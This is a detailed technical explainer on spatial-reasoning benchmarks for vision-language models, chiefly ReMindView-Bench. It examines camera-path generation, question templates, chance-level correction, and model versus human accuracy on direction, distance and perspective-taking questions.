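InfiniBench produces a video instead of four still pictures. Wang and colleagues wanted the shortest camera path that gives a clear view of every object relevant to the task, so they adapted a method robots use to explore unfamiliar places. The camera stays at a fixed height, normally eye level, and never tilts sideways, so the program chooses only the camera's position on the floor, its heading and how far it points up or down.

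The camera usually starts at a door. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Find the nearest target that the camera has not visited.
2. Sample random positions near that target, with the camera pointing at it.
3. Check that the position is on free floor, that the target fits in the picture and that other objects do not hide too much of it.
4. Plan a route to the chosen position with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network of points.
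5. Move the camera, mark the target as visited and look for the next one.

Always going to the nearest target does not guarantee the shortest path overall, even though Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route to each one. Suppose a door is in the middle of a long wall, with a lamp 1 m to the right, a chair 1.5 m to the left and a desk 4 m to the right. If the camera has to reach each object, the program sends it to the lamp, back to the chair and then to the desk, a total of 9 m. Starting with the chair would take 7 m. The longer path still shows every object, but it passes the lamp twice.

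The written description and the pseudocode also differ on how the program chooses a camera position. In the text, Wang and colleagues pick the best candidate, for example the one with the least occlusion. The pseudocode accepts the first candidate whose occlusion falls within a required range. In the text, the process continues until the camera has captured every object, but the pseudocode removes a target from the list even if no candidate passes, so the camera may never get a clear view of that object.

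The required range lets InfiniBench users ask for a video in which objects are partly hidden, an option ReMindView-Bench lacks. The program then looks for camera positions that give such views. Users can also set the camera's height, which Wang and colleagues did to compare videos taken from 1 m and 2.5 m.

Video also takes longer to render than a few stills. At the quality setting normally recommended for images without visible noise, one frame takes about five minutes. Wang and colleagues reduced this to about ten seconds by tracing far fewer light paths per pixel and removing the noise afterwards, which blurs some fine textures.

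### What video adds to the task

Each frame of a video overlaps with the next, so a model can follow the camera's movement in small steps instead of working out a 90° jump between two pictures. But it also has to remember objects that have left the picture and recognise them if they come back. Wang and colleagues suspect that models sometimes fail to do this and count the same object twice, since their counts tend to be too high. A model that overcounts chairs in a video may therefore represent the room's layout correctly but fail to recognise a chair it has already counted.

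Some of InfiniBench's questions test memory directly by asking in what order objects appear. The answer depends on the camera's path as well as the room, so starting from a different door could change the correct order even if the furniture stayed in place. Objects near the door will also tend to appear early because the camera goes to the nearest target first.

Models also receive still pictures in a particular order. *Lost in Space* (2026) tested whether models can tell how a camera moved between two pictures, then swapped the pictures in 300 of the questions. The swap should reverse the correct answer, for example from left to right. GPT-5, the best of the models tested, reversed its answer only 59.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The swap alone cannot show whether the order of the pictures confused the model or it was mostly guessing about the movement,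 because both would lead to inconsistent answers.

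## How positions become questions and answers

The answers in ReMindView-Bench come from scene metadata, not from the images. The metadata records exactly where every object and camera is, which way each one faces, and which objects each camera can see. A program fills a question template with visible objects, computes the correct answer from the coordinates, and adds other objects or directions as wrong options.

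### Computing a direction

A relative direction depends on a standpoint, a heading and a target. Xue and colleagues name eight directions but do not publish the angles that separate them, so these steps assume eight sectors of 45°.

1. Take the bearing from the standpoint to the target, measured clockwise from north, so that east is 90° and west is −90°. For a target x metres to the east and y metres to the north, the bearing is atan2(x, y), the angle whose tangent is x/y, in the correct quarter of the circle.
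2. Subtract the heading. If the result is outside the range from −180° to 180°, add or subtract 360°.
3. Look up the sector. Front runs from −22.5° to 22.5°, front-right from 22.5° to 67.5°, and so on. Negative angles are to the left, and anything beyond 157.5° on either side is behind.

Suppose a camera at (0, 0) faces north, a chair at (2, 2) faces east and a lamp stands at (−1, 3), with all positions in metres. The table shows where the lamp is from each standpoint.

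| Standpoint | Way to the lamp | Bearing | Heading | Bearing minus heading | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1 m west, 3 m north | −18.4° | 0° | −18.4° | Front |
| Chair | 3 m west, 1 m north | −71.6° | 90° | −161.6° | Behind |
| Chair, after a left turn | 3 m west, 1 m north | −71.6° | 0° | −71.6° | Left |

All three results are only 4.1° from the edge of a sector. If the lamp stood 25 cm further west, it would be to the front-left of the camera instead of in front of it, and few people could judge that from a picture. A generator can avoid such cases by discarding questions whose target lies within a set margin of an edge, and a margin of 5° would remove all three. Margins of 5° on each side of the eight edges would cover 80° of the circle, so if targets were spread evenly in all directions, the generator would lose 22 percent of its direction questions.

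Other benchmarks divide the circle differently. *Thinking in Space* (2024) introduced VSI-Bench, which has three levels of difficulty. The easy level offers only left and right. The medium level adds "back" for anything that takes a turn of at least 135° to face, and the hard level uses four quadrants, such as front-left. From the chair, the lamp would be at the back on the medium level and to the back-left on the hard level. Both answers are correct because each question includes its own rule. ReMindView-Bench's templates give no angles, so the boundary between "behind" and "back-left" is undefined.

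### Computing a distance

For relative distance, Xue and colleagues compare straight-line distances between the centres of objects or between camera positions. On the floor plan, the distance between two points is √(x² + y²), where x and y are the differences between their coordinates. The chair is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83 m from the camera and the lamp is √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16 m away, so the chair is nearer.

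The lamp is also √(3² + 1²) = 3.16 m from the chair. The camera and the chair are therefore equally far from the lamp, so the question of which is nearer to it has no answer.

Exact ties like this are rare in generated rooms, where positions have many decimal places. Near ties are more common, and a program that rejects only exact ties would keep them. *From Flatland to Space* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPAR-Bench, a test built from 3D indoor datasets. It treats a spatial relation as indistinguishable if the coordinates or distances differ by less than 0.1 m. By that standard, the 33 cm difference between the chair's and the lamp's distances is large enough for a valid question.

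### The 22 templates

Xue and colleagues wrote 22 templates, which fall into nine groups. The examples here are paraphrases.

| Relation | Query type | Viewpoint | Templates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camera positions | Distance | No label | 2 | Which picture was taken farthest from picture 1? |
| Two camera positions | Direction | No label | 2 | How did you move between pictures 1 and 2? |
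| Camera and object | Distance | Camera | 2 | In picture 1, what is nearest to you? |
| Camera and object | Distance | Object | 2 | If you stand at the lamp, what is nearest to you? |
| Camera and object | Direction | Camera | 2 | In picture 1, where is the lamp from you? |
| Camera and object | Direction | Object | 4 | If you face the way the sofa does and turn left, where is the lamp? |
| Two objects | Distance | Camera | 2 | What is nearest to the lamp? |
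| Two objects | Direction | Camera | 2 | In picture 1, what is to the left of the lamp? |
| Two objects | Direction | Object | 4 | From the sofa, where is the lamp relative to the bookcase? |

The "camera and object" relation type includes questions that place the reader at an object, because the reader's imagined position replaces the camera's. The two ways of asking what is nearest to the lamp therefore differ in both relation type and perspective label. If a researcher asked both about the same room with the same answer options, any difference in accuracy would come from the wording.

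The templates also explain why direction questions are more common for some relations than others. Six of the eight templates about two objects concern direction, as do six of the ten about a camera and an object and two of the four about camera positions. These proportions are close to the shares of direction questions in the finished benchmark.

Four of the templates add a turn, so the program updates the heading before subtracting it. In the last row of the lamp example, a left turn at the chair changes the answer from "behind" to "left". A model that works out the layout correctly but turns the wrong way would answer "right".

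To find where one object in a picture is relative to another, a program can measure the bearing from the second object to the first and subtract the camera's heading. For example, if the bearing from a chair to a lamp is −71.6° and the camera's heading is 0°, the result is −71.6°. The lamp is therefore to the left of the chair, as a person looking at the picture would also say.

Front and behind are less straightforward. Suppose a stool stands at (2, 1). The bearing from the chair to the stool is 180°, so the same calculation puts the stool behind the chair. Most English speakers looking at the picture would say the stool is in front of the chair, because it is on the camera's side. From the chair's own point of view, the stool is on the right. The questions refer to a picture, which rules out the chair's point of view, but Xue and colleagues do not state which of the other two conventions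 their software follows. A model that uses the opposite convention will reverse front and behind even if it represents the room's layout correctly.

Questions about camera positions have a different problem in object-centric sets. The four cameras form a square, so each has two others equally near it. The question of which picture was taken closest to picture 1 therefore has a single correct answer only if one of the two nearest pictures is missing from the options, or if the software has moved a camera to get a clear view.

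### Which questions the filters remove

An answer can always be computed from coordinates, even for questions that don't make sense to ask, so Xue and colleagues filter the options and then the finished questions.

One filter keeps answer options from overlapping in direction. If the question is which object is to your right, the program does not offer both an object to the right and one to the front-right, since either could pass for the answer. This partly replaces a margin at the sector edges. The lamp at −161.6° is close to the edge of its sector, but it is a fair answer to "what is behind you?" as long as no other option is to the back-left.

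Something similar seems to happen when the options are directions instead of objects. *ReMindView-Bench Dataset* includes two such samples, and neither has a wrong option next to the correct direction. One offers front, left, back-left and back, and the answer is front. If this is a general rule, an option can't be correct when a neighbouring direction is also offered, so a model could rule out left, back-left and back without looking at the pictures.

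Another filter prevents objects with the same or similar labels, such as a brown sofa and a black sofa, from being options in the same question. This is presumably so that a model isn't marked wrong for confusing colours. *SIMS-V* (Brown, Ray and colleagues, 2025) generates training questions about videos of simulated homes. Its distance questions instead state that if there are several objects of one kind, the nearest one counts.

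The label filter may not cover the object named in the question. One sample asks what is closest to the shell and lists a shell among the options. Either the program compared the shell with itself, or the room has a second shell and the reader cannot tell which one the question means. Comparing the options with the wording of the question would have caught either problem.

A third filter removes pairs of objects with a large "vertical overlap". This most likely means that one object is above the other, such as a vase on a table. All eight directions are horizontal, so whether the vase is to the left or right of the table has no good answer. The phrase could also mean that the two objects occupy the same range of heights, but that filter would remove almost every pair of furniture items on the floor.

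Finally, a quality check removes questions with ambiguous directions, tied distances, contradictions between views, or a template that does not suit the room. Xue and colleagues give no thresholds for any of these criteria, so the lamp questions might pass or fail depending on how many degrees the software requires.

The whole process is automatic, and experience with SPAR-Bench suggests that automatic checks miss a fair number of bad questions. Zhang and colleagues also skipped objects with overlapping bounding boxes (the smallest boxes that contain them), but then had people spend about 140 hours inspecting 8,000 generated questions. The reviewers checked for vague wording, misleading options, ambiguous answers and factual errors, and kept 7,207 questions (90 percent). ReMindView-Bench may have a smaller share of bad questions, because much of SPAR-Bench comes from scans, which have errors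 that generated rooms do not. Still, people scored 81.5 percent on a sample of 660 ReMindView-Bench questions, and some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable responses to unclear questions.

### What a question can leave open

Some questions are ambiguous because an object has no visible front. Asking the reader to face the same way as an object makes sense for a sofa or a microwave, but not for a round table. The table still has a heading in the metadata, because every 3D model has axes, but a picture doesn't show it. The code pittisl published has a folder of names and orientations for each room, so a person or program has assigned headings to objects. The paper does not explain how, or whether these questions exclude objects without a front.

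VSI-Bench avoids the problem by naming a second object to face, so the direction the first object faces doesn't matter. Suppose a round table stands at (2, 5) in the example room. If you stand by the table and face the lamp, your heading is −123.7°, and the chair is 56° to your left. Zhang and colleagues use the same method, moving an imaginary camera to one object and pointing it at another. But such questions never test whether a model can see which way a sofa faces, which is a large part of taking the sofa's perspective.

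When a direction question uses a large object as the standpoint, the answer can depend on where on the object the reader imagines standing. Suppose the reader stands at the centre of a 2 m long bed, facing its foot. A wardrobe 1 m ahead and 1.5 m to the right is at 56°, or front-right. From the foot of the bed, the same wardrobe is at 90°, directly to the right. The second answer is at least as natural as the first, because people don't normally stand in the middle of a bed. For this reason, *ReVSI* excludes objects that cover more than 1 m² of floor as standpoints, one of several stricter rules it applies to direction questions.

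Size also affects which object counts as closest. Suppose you are looking at a 2 m sofa from one end, with its centre 1.8 m away, and a 40 cm wide stool with its centre 1.5 m away. The stool is nearer by ReMindView-Bench's centre-to-centre rule. But the near end of the sofa is 0.8 m away and the edge of the stool is 1.3 m away, so you would reach the sofa first. VSI-Bench measures from the closest points and specifies this in the question, whereas ReMindView-Bench's templates use only "closest" or "furthest".

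A model can also use the wrong measure when the question specifies the right one. In *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking the exact positions and sizes of objects along with each video. The model scored 58.4 percent on questions about the distance between the nearest surfaces of two objects. Almost all of its wrong answers were within 5 percent of the distance between the objects' centres. When a program computed the surface distance and gave it to the model, the score rose to 100 percent. A model that measures between centres by default would use the right measure on ReMindView-Bench and the wrong one on VSI-Bench, even if it understood the room equally well in both.

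It is also unclear whether distance includes height. Suppose a painting hangs above a sofa, with its centre 0.5 m behind the sofa's centre and 1.2 m higher. A lamp stands 1.1 m to the side, with its centre 0.4 m higher than the sofa's. The painting is nearer to the sofa on the floor plan (0.5 m against 1.1 m), but the lamp is nearer in three dimensions (1.17 m against 1.3 m). The paper's phrase "Euclidean distances between object centers" suggests three dimensions, but the directions and the instructions to the model involve only the horizontal plane.

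### The chance level

The chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing. It is 50 percent with two options, 33.3 percent with three and 25 percent with four. ReMindView-Bench includes questions with two, three and four options, probably because the filters often leave fewer than four usable options.

| Options | Questions | Share of the benchmark | Expected correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
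| 2 | 9,258 | 18.5% | 4,629 |
| 3 | 13,868 | 27.7% | 4,623 |
| 4 | 26,874 | 53.8% | 6,719 |
| Total | 50,000 | 100% | 15,970 |

With 15,970 correct guesses out of 50,000, the chance level is 31.9 percent. Xue and colleagues report 30.9 percent but do not explain how they obtained that figure.

They may have simulated the guesses. *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), a test of predictive spatial reasoning, gets its baseline from a program that picks options at random, so the result depends partly on luck. But with 50,000 questions, luck would typically shift the figure by only 0.2 points. A gap of a full point must have another cause, such as averaging over categories of different sizes or using a slightly different set of questions.

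The chance baseline for questions about two camera positions is also surprisingly low, at 31.2 percent. In three of the four templates, the answer is one of the other three pictures, so chance should be at least 33.3 percent on these. The fourth template is about how the camera moved, and its published sample also has three options. Either some of these questions have an extra option or the reported figure is too low.

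The difference between the reported and calculated chance levels matters little for the best models but a great deal for the weakest. SpatialVLM and InternVL3.5-2B both scored 31.6 percent, which is above the reported level but below the calculated one.

A model can also score without understanding by always giving the most common answer, which beats random guessing when the answers are unevenly distributed. For VSI-Bench's direction questions, Brown and colleagues list baselines of 36.1 percent for random guessing and 47.9 percent for the most common answer. A model that scored 45 percent would look competent against the first baseline but fall below the second.

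Some models also favour a particular answer letter. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) describes a remedy called circular evaluation, which repeats a question with k options k times and puts each option in a different position each time. A model that always answers "A" is then right exactly once in k attempts, the same rate as random guessing.

### Correcting a score for chance

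Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random. If the chance level is c, its accuracy will be k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the chance-corrected score:

k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

The result is 0 for pure guessing, 1 for a perfect score and negative for anything worse than guessing. *None of the Others* (2025), a study of multiple-choice tests for language models, uses the same formula under the name Cohen's kappa.

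*SITE* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the correction for guessing on a spatial benchmark whose questions have two to six options. *GT-VLM* (2026) shows how this version scores each question. A correct answer adds 1 minus the chance of guessing correctly, and a wrong answer subtracts that chance. With four options, a model gains 0.75 or loses 0.25, and with two it gains or loses 0.5. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives the corrected score. The model in *GT-VLM* answered 5,135 of SITE's 8,068 questions correctly, or 63.6 percent, for a corrected score of 48.2 percent.

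The correction changes the picture for ReMindView-Bench even more, because most scores are close to chance. These are results for the people and for some of the models, released in 2024 and 2025, that Xue and colleagues tested:

| | Accuracy | Corrected, chance 30.9% | Corrected, chance 31.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81.5% | 73.2% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.1% | 17.7% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 11.1% | 9.8% |
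| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.2% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 25.3% | −8.1% | −9.8% |

Gemini's accuracy is just over half that of people, but its corrected score is less than a quarter of theirs. The comparison is approximate because people answered only the sample of 660 questions, which has 30 from each template and may have a different mix of options from the full benchmark. Gemini scored almost the same on both.

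InternVL3.5-8B scored worse than random guessing, but it did not necessarily misunderstand the rooms. Xue and colleagues require an exact match with the stored answer, so a correct choice in the wrong format may be marked wrong, while a random guesser always gives a valid answer. The evaluation in *GT-VLM* replaces unreadable answers with a random choice, which keeps formatting problems from pushing a score below chance.

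Scores can also fall below chance because the wrong options are tempting. In *Same Space or Not*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed models four pictures of a room, one taken after something in the room had been changed, and asked which picture did not fit. Some of the rooms came from Infinigen and ProcTHOR. Five of the six models scored below the chance level of 25 percent, and the best, GPT-6 Astra Pro, scored 39.7 percent. When the change was a rotated object, Astra Pro scored 7.2 percent, for a corrected score of −24 percent, while people were right 76 percent of the time. Cao and colleagues deliberately included unchanged pictures that looked as if something had changed, for example because an object was out of view. In a trial with 100 questions, the models' errors were concentrated on these pictures.

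The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. The corrected score is therefore too low when wrong options are tempting and too high when they are easy to rule out. If a model eliminates the shell from the three options in the sample question, its chance of guessing correctly rises from 33 to 50 percent, which can raise its corrected score even if it has no spatial knowledge.

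The correction is most useful for comparing question types with different numbers of options. In object-centric sets, direction and distance questions have similar reported chance levels, 30.9 and 31.9 percent. The level is 32.2 percent for cross-frame questions but 25.8 percent for questions about a single picture. A model that scored 40 percent on both would have a corrected score of 11.5 percent on cross-frame questions and 19.1 percent on single-picture questions, a weakness in combining views that would not show in the uncorrected scores.

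## Direction, distance and perspective-taking

Xue and colleagues tested 15 VLMs from 2024 and 2025 on ReMindView-Bench. Three are commercial: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine are open general-purpose models from the Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA families, and three are specialised for spatial reasoning. Every model was tested zero-shot, meaning without prior training on the benchmark's questions, and received the four-step instructions.

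Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models at 43.1 percent, followed by GPT-4o at 38.6 percent and Qwen2.5-VL-32B at 37.5 percent. People scored 81.5 percent. Nine more models scored between 31 and 35 percent, close to chance, and three scored below chance. Specialising in spatial reasoning did not help much. SpaceQwen2.5-VL scored 28.4 percent, less than any of the three Qwen2.5-VL models.

### Direction is harder than distance

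All 15 models scored lower on direction than on distance with both camera patterns, and so did people. The table gives the percentages for people and the four strongest general-purpose models from different families.

| | Object-centric, direction | Object-centric, distance | View-centric, direction | View-centric, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.3 | 88.7 | 74.3 | 86.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1 | 46.3 | 35.4 | 54.8 |
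| GPT-4o | 37.4 | 43.2 | 29.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 35.4 | 43.1 | 32.1 | 45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2 | 37.8 | 28.2 | 47.7 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 31.2 |

Some gap between direction and distance scores is expected, because direction, unlike distance, depends on a heading. But the size of the gap depends surprisingly strongly on the camera setup. Gemini's gap is 5.2 points with object-centric pictures and 19.4 points with view-centric ones, while the gap for people grows only from 8.4 to 11.8 points.

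One likely reason is that view-centric pictures make some distance questions easier. All four pictures come from the same spot, so a model can find the object nearest to the camera by estimating depth in each picture separately, without working out how the pictures fit together. In an object-centric set, each picture comes from a different spot, so an object that appears only in the third picture may be close to the third camera but far from the first.

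The two sets of distance questions also differ in content. Questions about which picture was taken nearer to another occur only in object-centric sets. If the remaining questions divide evenly between the two patterns, these picture questions make up about 43 percent of the object-centric distance questions. The increase from 46.3 to 54.8 percent may therefore reflect the different questions as well as the different cameras.

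Low view-centric scores on direction are harder to explain. Some of these questions need little more than the turn stated in the instructions. For example, an object in the middle of the second picture is to the left of someone facing the direction shown in the first. But Gemini scored only 4.9 points above chance on view-centric direction questions overall. Xue and colleagues do not give separate scores for the easy cases, so the failures could all come from questions that also place the reader at an object.

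They also do not separate the axes. Tversky's chapter describes how people are slower to recall what is to their left or right than what is in front of or behind them. If models share that difficulty, they should often confuse left with right but seldom front with behind. The benchmark has the answers needed to check this.

### Own view and changed perspective

With object-centric pictures, Gemini scored 47.9 percent on questions from the camera's viewpoint and 42.6 percent on questions from another viewpoint. Xue and colleagues treat such drops as evidence that models cannot keep a layout stable when the viewpoint changes. They report a drop of more than 4 percent, but it ranges from 1.5 to 11.3 points across the 15 models.

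People's accuracy fell by more points than Gemini's. It dropped from 87.4 to 76.1 percent with object-centric pictures and from 83.4 to 75.9 percent with view-centric ones, where Gemini's dropped from 42.8 to 39.9 percent. A drop in accuracy alone therefore cannot distinguish models from people.

Whether the change of perspective affects people more than models depends on the measure, because people start much further above chance. With object-centric pictures, Gemini lost 30 percent of its margin over random guessing and people lost 20 percent. But people's error rate almost doubled, from 12.6 to 23.9 percent, while Gemini's rose by a tenth. Most models had hardly any margin to lose, and 12 of the 15 scored below the reported chance level on changed-perspective questions with object-centric pictures.

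### How much of the perspective gap comes from direction

Eight of the ten changed-perspective templates concern direction, compared with four of the eight own-view templates. Since direction questions are harder for models, they would score lower on changed-perspective questions even if taking another perspective added no difficulty.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Let a be a model's accuracy on direction and b its accuracy on distance, and assume that perspective makes no difference. If the questions follow the templates, the gap between own-view and changed-perspective scores is

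(0.5a + 0.5b) − (0.2b + 0.8a) = 0.3(b − a)

The table compares this with the reported gaps, in percentage points.

| | Distance minus direction | Gap from the mix alone | Reported perspective gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, object-centric | 8.4 | 2.5 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, object-centric | 5.2 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| People, view-centric | 11.8 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, view-centric | 19.4 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
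| GPT-4o, view-centric | 21.7 | 6.5 | 4.4 |

The mix of questions explains just under a third of Gemini's gap with object-centric pictures, but with view-centric pictures it predicts a gap twice as large as Xue and colleagues found.

The estimate is rough, because the mixing works in both directions. Without the questions about camera positions, two thirds of the direction templates change the perspective, but only a third of the distance templates do. Part of the direction gap is therefore a perspective gap. For view-centric sets, which have no camera-position questions, two equations can separate the effects. Let d be the points lost because a question is about direction and p the points lost because it changes the perspective. For Gemini:

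0.3d + p = 2.9

d + 0.33p = 19.4

For Gemini, the solution is d ≈ 20.5 and p ≈ −3.2. For people, the same method gives d ≈ 10.3 and p ≈ 4.4. On these figures, changing the perspective lowers people's scores by a few points but does not lower Gemini's.

Gemini's view-centric direction score is so low that a change of perspective can lower it only slightly, so these results do not show that Gemini takes other perspectives easily. The equations treat the two effects as additive, which fails when scores are near chance. The data support the claim that models are bad at direction questions much more strongly than the claim that perspective-taking is a separate weakness.

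### What a matched comparison would need

The simplest improvement would be to report direction scores separately for each perspective, which Xue and colleagues could do with the answers they already have. ReMindView-Bench has roughly 9,400 direction questions from the viewer's own perspective and 17,250 from a changed perspective, if the camera-and-object distance questions divide evenly.

The changed-perspective and own-view questions would still differ in other ways. Half of the changed-perspective direction templates add a turn, such as "then turn left", and none of the own-view templates do. The changed-perspective questions also mention an extra object to specify where the reader is standing. A model might fail them because of the longer wording or the additional turn.

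A matched pair of questions would use the same pictures, target and answer options, and each direction would be the correct answer equally often. One question could be where the lamp is from the camera, and the other where it is from the sofa. Neither would involve a further turn.

An even stricter test would keep the wording fixed and change only the camera position. The camera and the sofa face the same way in a picture taken from behind the sofa, but their headings differ by 90° in one taken from the side and by 180° in one taken from the front. If accuracy changed with this angle, the wording could not be the cause. The model would have to see only one picture at a time, because if it were given four taken around the sofa, it could use the one from behind.

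### The right turn in the wrong frame

Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026), in *SPINBENCH*, came closer to a matched comparison by changing only the reference frame in the question. They showed two photographs of a person who had turned their head and asked which way the person had turned. One version of the question specified the viewer's perspective and the other the person's own. Both versions used the same photographs and offered two answer options.

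Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly about 97 percent of the time from the viewer's perspective and 17 percent of the time from the person's. A model that could not detect the turn would have scored around 50 percent on both. Gemini evidently detected it, but gave the viewer's answer even when the opposite answer was correct. GPT-5 did not have this bias and scored 81 and 78 percent.

People scored about 80 percent from the person's perspective but only 63 percent from the viewer's, probably because some of them used the person's perspective for both. People, like models, can favor one perspective, but Gemini's preference was stronger and was for the viewer's.

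This matters for ReMindView-Bench because the same score can come from random guessing or from consistently using the wrong frame of reference. A researcher could tell these apart by counting how often a model's wrong answer would have been right from the camera's viewpoint, but only if the options include the answer that is right from that viewpoint.

### Comparisons with different pictures

Li and colleagues designed ViewSpatial-Bench to compare how well models answer spatial questions from the camera's viewpoint and from a person's. It has about 5,700 questions, split almost evenly between the two. According to the paper's abstract, models get reasonable scores from the camera's viewpoint and lower ones from a person's, but the average scores in the paper are higher from a person's viewpoint (35.7 percent) than from the camera's (33.2 percent).

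Neither result measures perspective-taking alone, because the five tasks also differ in their pictures and chance levels. For relative direction, the camera questions use scanned rooms, while the person questions use everyday photographs. GPT-4o scored about the same on both, with 41.5 percent on the camera questions and 40.9 percent on the person questions. Random guessing would yield 25.2 and 31.1 percent, so its chance-corrected scores are 21.8 and 14.1 percent.

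Questions about which way someone is looking further raise the average score for the person's perspective. On these questions, GPT-4o scored 43.0 percent when the answer was relative to the person's own body and 19.6 percent when it was relative to the camera. Most people look roughly straight ahead, so a model could often get the body-relative answer right by guessing "front", without working out the person's viewpoint.

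Two tasks set in the scanned rooms allow a better comparison. One is to say where one object is from another as the camera sees them. The other is to say where an object would be for someone standing at a second object and facing a third. The 11 models that Li and colleagues tested without special training averaged 38.9 percent on the first task and 26.5 percent on the second, where chance is 26.3 percent. The second task is also harder in other ways, because it uses several pictures and involves three objects. Even so, the gap suggests that the models have difficulty with imagined positions that the similar overall averages don't show.

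### Why a quarter turn is harder than a half turn

Two controlled tests of perspective change found that models do not follow the pattern in Shepard and Metzler's experiment, where response times grew with the angle of rotation.

One is a part of SpinBench that uses Infinigen scenes with household objects on a table. The model sees the scene from the front and has to work out how two objects would appear from the back or from the side. In some versions, the question also states how the objects are arranged in the front view. These are the chance-corrected scores, in percent:

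| Task | People | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right in the picture itself | 91 | 95 | 94 |
| Relation as seen from the back | 96 | 94 | 100 |
| Relation as seen from the side | 89 | 38 | 15 |
| From the side, with the front-view relation stated | 89 | 53 | 38 |
| Choosing the picture taken from a new viewpoint | 86 | 22 | 12 |

Both models matched people on half turns but fell far behind on quarter turns, a difference that an overall perspective-taking score would conceal. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report that seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were almost perfect when the question stated the relation. Their detailed results support this for views from the back, but for side views with the same help, GPT-4o's corrected score was −12 percent and Claude Sonnet 4's was 14 percent.

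If an observer sees a lamp x metres to the right of a chair and y metres further away, the lamp's position relative to the chair is (x, y). It becomes (−x, −y) if the observer walks round to the opposite side, and (y, −x) if the observer walks round to the right-hand side instead.

If a lamp is 2 m to the right of another object and 1 m further away, it will be to the left and nearer from the opposite side. A model can get this answer by replacing each direction word with its opposite, without working out the new view. From the right-hand side, the lamp is 1 m to the right and 2 m nearer. The sideways distance and the depth have swapped, so replacing words with their opposites gives the wrong answer.

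Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues (2026), in *CVT-Bench*, gave each model a single view of a scene and asked it to describe how pairs of objects would be arranged from above and from other positions around a full circle, in steps of 45°. The benchmark has 11,833 questions about 100 computer-generated scenes of simple shapes and 100 scanned indoor scenes. The table shows how often the answers were completely right, averaged over five models and three ways of presenting the scene.

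| Change of viewpoint | Generated scenes | Scanned scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal (45°, 135°, 225° or 315°) | 46% | 27% |
| Quarter turn (90° or 270°) | 57% | 38% |
| Half turn (180°) | 82% | 53% |

The models found the largest change of direction, a half turn, the easiest. For quarter turns of a generated scene, 74 to 82 percent of the wrong answers that gave two relations fit the original view or a half turn instead, depending on the model and how it received the scene.

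In ReMindView-Bench, the angle between the camera's heading and the object's heading could therefore matter as much as the perspective label. Furniture in Infinigen rooms mostly faces one of four directions, so many of these angles will be close to 90° or 180°. An average score across all angles depends on how many questions the benchmark has at each one.

### Misreading the picture or failing to turn it

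A model that wrongly answers a question about a new viewpoint may have misread the original picture. Zhang and colleagues removed that problem by stating the relation shown in the picture in the question itself. This raised GPT-5's corrected score for side views from 38 to 53 percent, while people's score stayed at 89 percent. Misreading the picture therefore explained part of GPT-5's difficulty, but more than half of the gap between GPT-5 and people remained.

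Vellamcheti and colleagues used another method to separate errors in reading a scene from errors in working out how it looks from another side. They treated each model's description of the original view as correct and computed what the model should then answer from the other sides. A model that misread the scene could still get full marks if its later answers were consistent with its mistaken description. On the generated scenes, the answers matched these predictions 94 percent of the time after a half turn but only about 65 percent after a quarter turn. Since errors in the original description did not count, the difference must come from the turn itself.

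They also checked whether all of a model's answers about a scene could be true at once. If the lamp is to the left of the chair from the front, it cannot also be to the left from the back. With pictures of the generated scenes, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were compatible for 97 percent of scenes, GPT-5.2's for 63 percent and Qwen 3.5 Plus's for 7 percent. Qwen's answers were mostly right one by one, with an F1 score of 73 percent, but seldom described a possible arrangement. (F1 gives partial credit when an answer contains some of the correct relations, and it penalises wrong ones.)

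Even Gemini became inconsistent when one prompt contained 20 scenes and their questions. Its answers were compatible for only 1 percent of scenes, and its F1 score fell from 94 to 68 percent. The drop came mainly from the content of the other scenes rather than the prompt's length. In a smaller matched test, Gemini's F1 score was 70 percent with the other scenes present and 88 percent when irrelevant text of the same length replaced them.

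Supplying the missing frame of reference is another way to find where the difficulty lies. In *LeRF*, Xiao, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B to mark the object or person whose viewpoint matters and to predict where its front, left and top point. A program then draws these directions on the picture as arrows, which the model can see when it answers.

On questions about an imagined observer, accuracy rose from 44.6 to 55.7 percent. Both training and the arrows contributed to this gain. A version trained without arrows scored 49.4 percent on test pictures without them and 55.4 percent on test pictures with them. When Xiao and colleagues rotated the arrows by 90°, the finished model lost 8 points on these questions, which shows that it was using the arrows.

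Working out which way "front" points is therefore one obstacle, but it cannot be the only one, since the model with arrows still got more than four in ten of these questions wrong. The training also lowered accuracy on questions from the camera's own viewpoint from 80.2 to 74.3 percent.

### Models released in 2026

The ReMindView-Bench scores cover models from 2024 and 2025, and later models do much better on some related tests. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4o scored 40.9 percent on locating things from the viewpoint of a person in a photograph. GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model, scored 77.2 percent when Xiao and colleagues ran the same task.

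More reasoning probably accounts for part of the improvement, since Claude Sonnet 5 scored 51.4 percent on this task at medium effort and 60.1 percent at high effort. Progress is also uneven. On questions about which way a person is looking relative to their own body, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 45.1 percent, barely more than GPT-4o's 43.0 percent.

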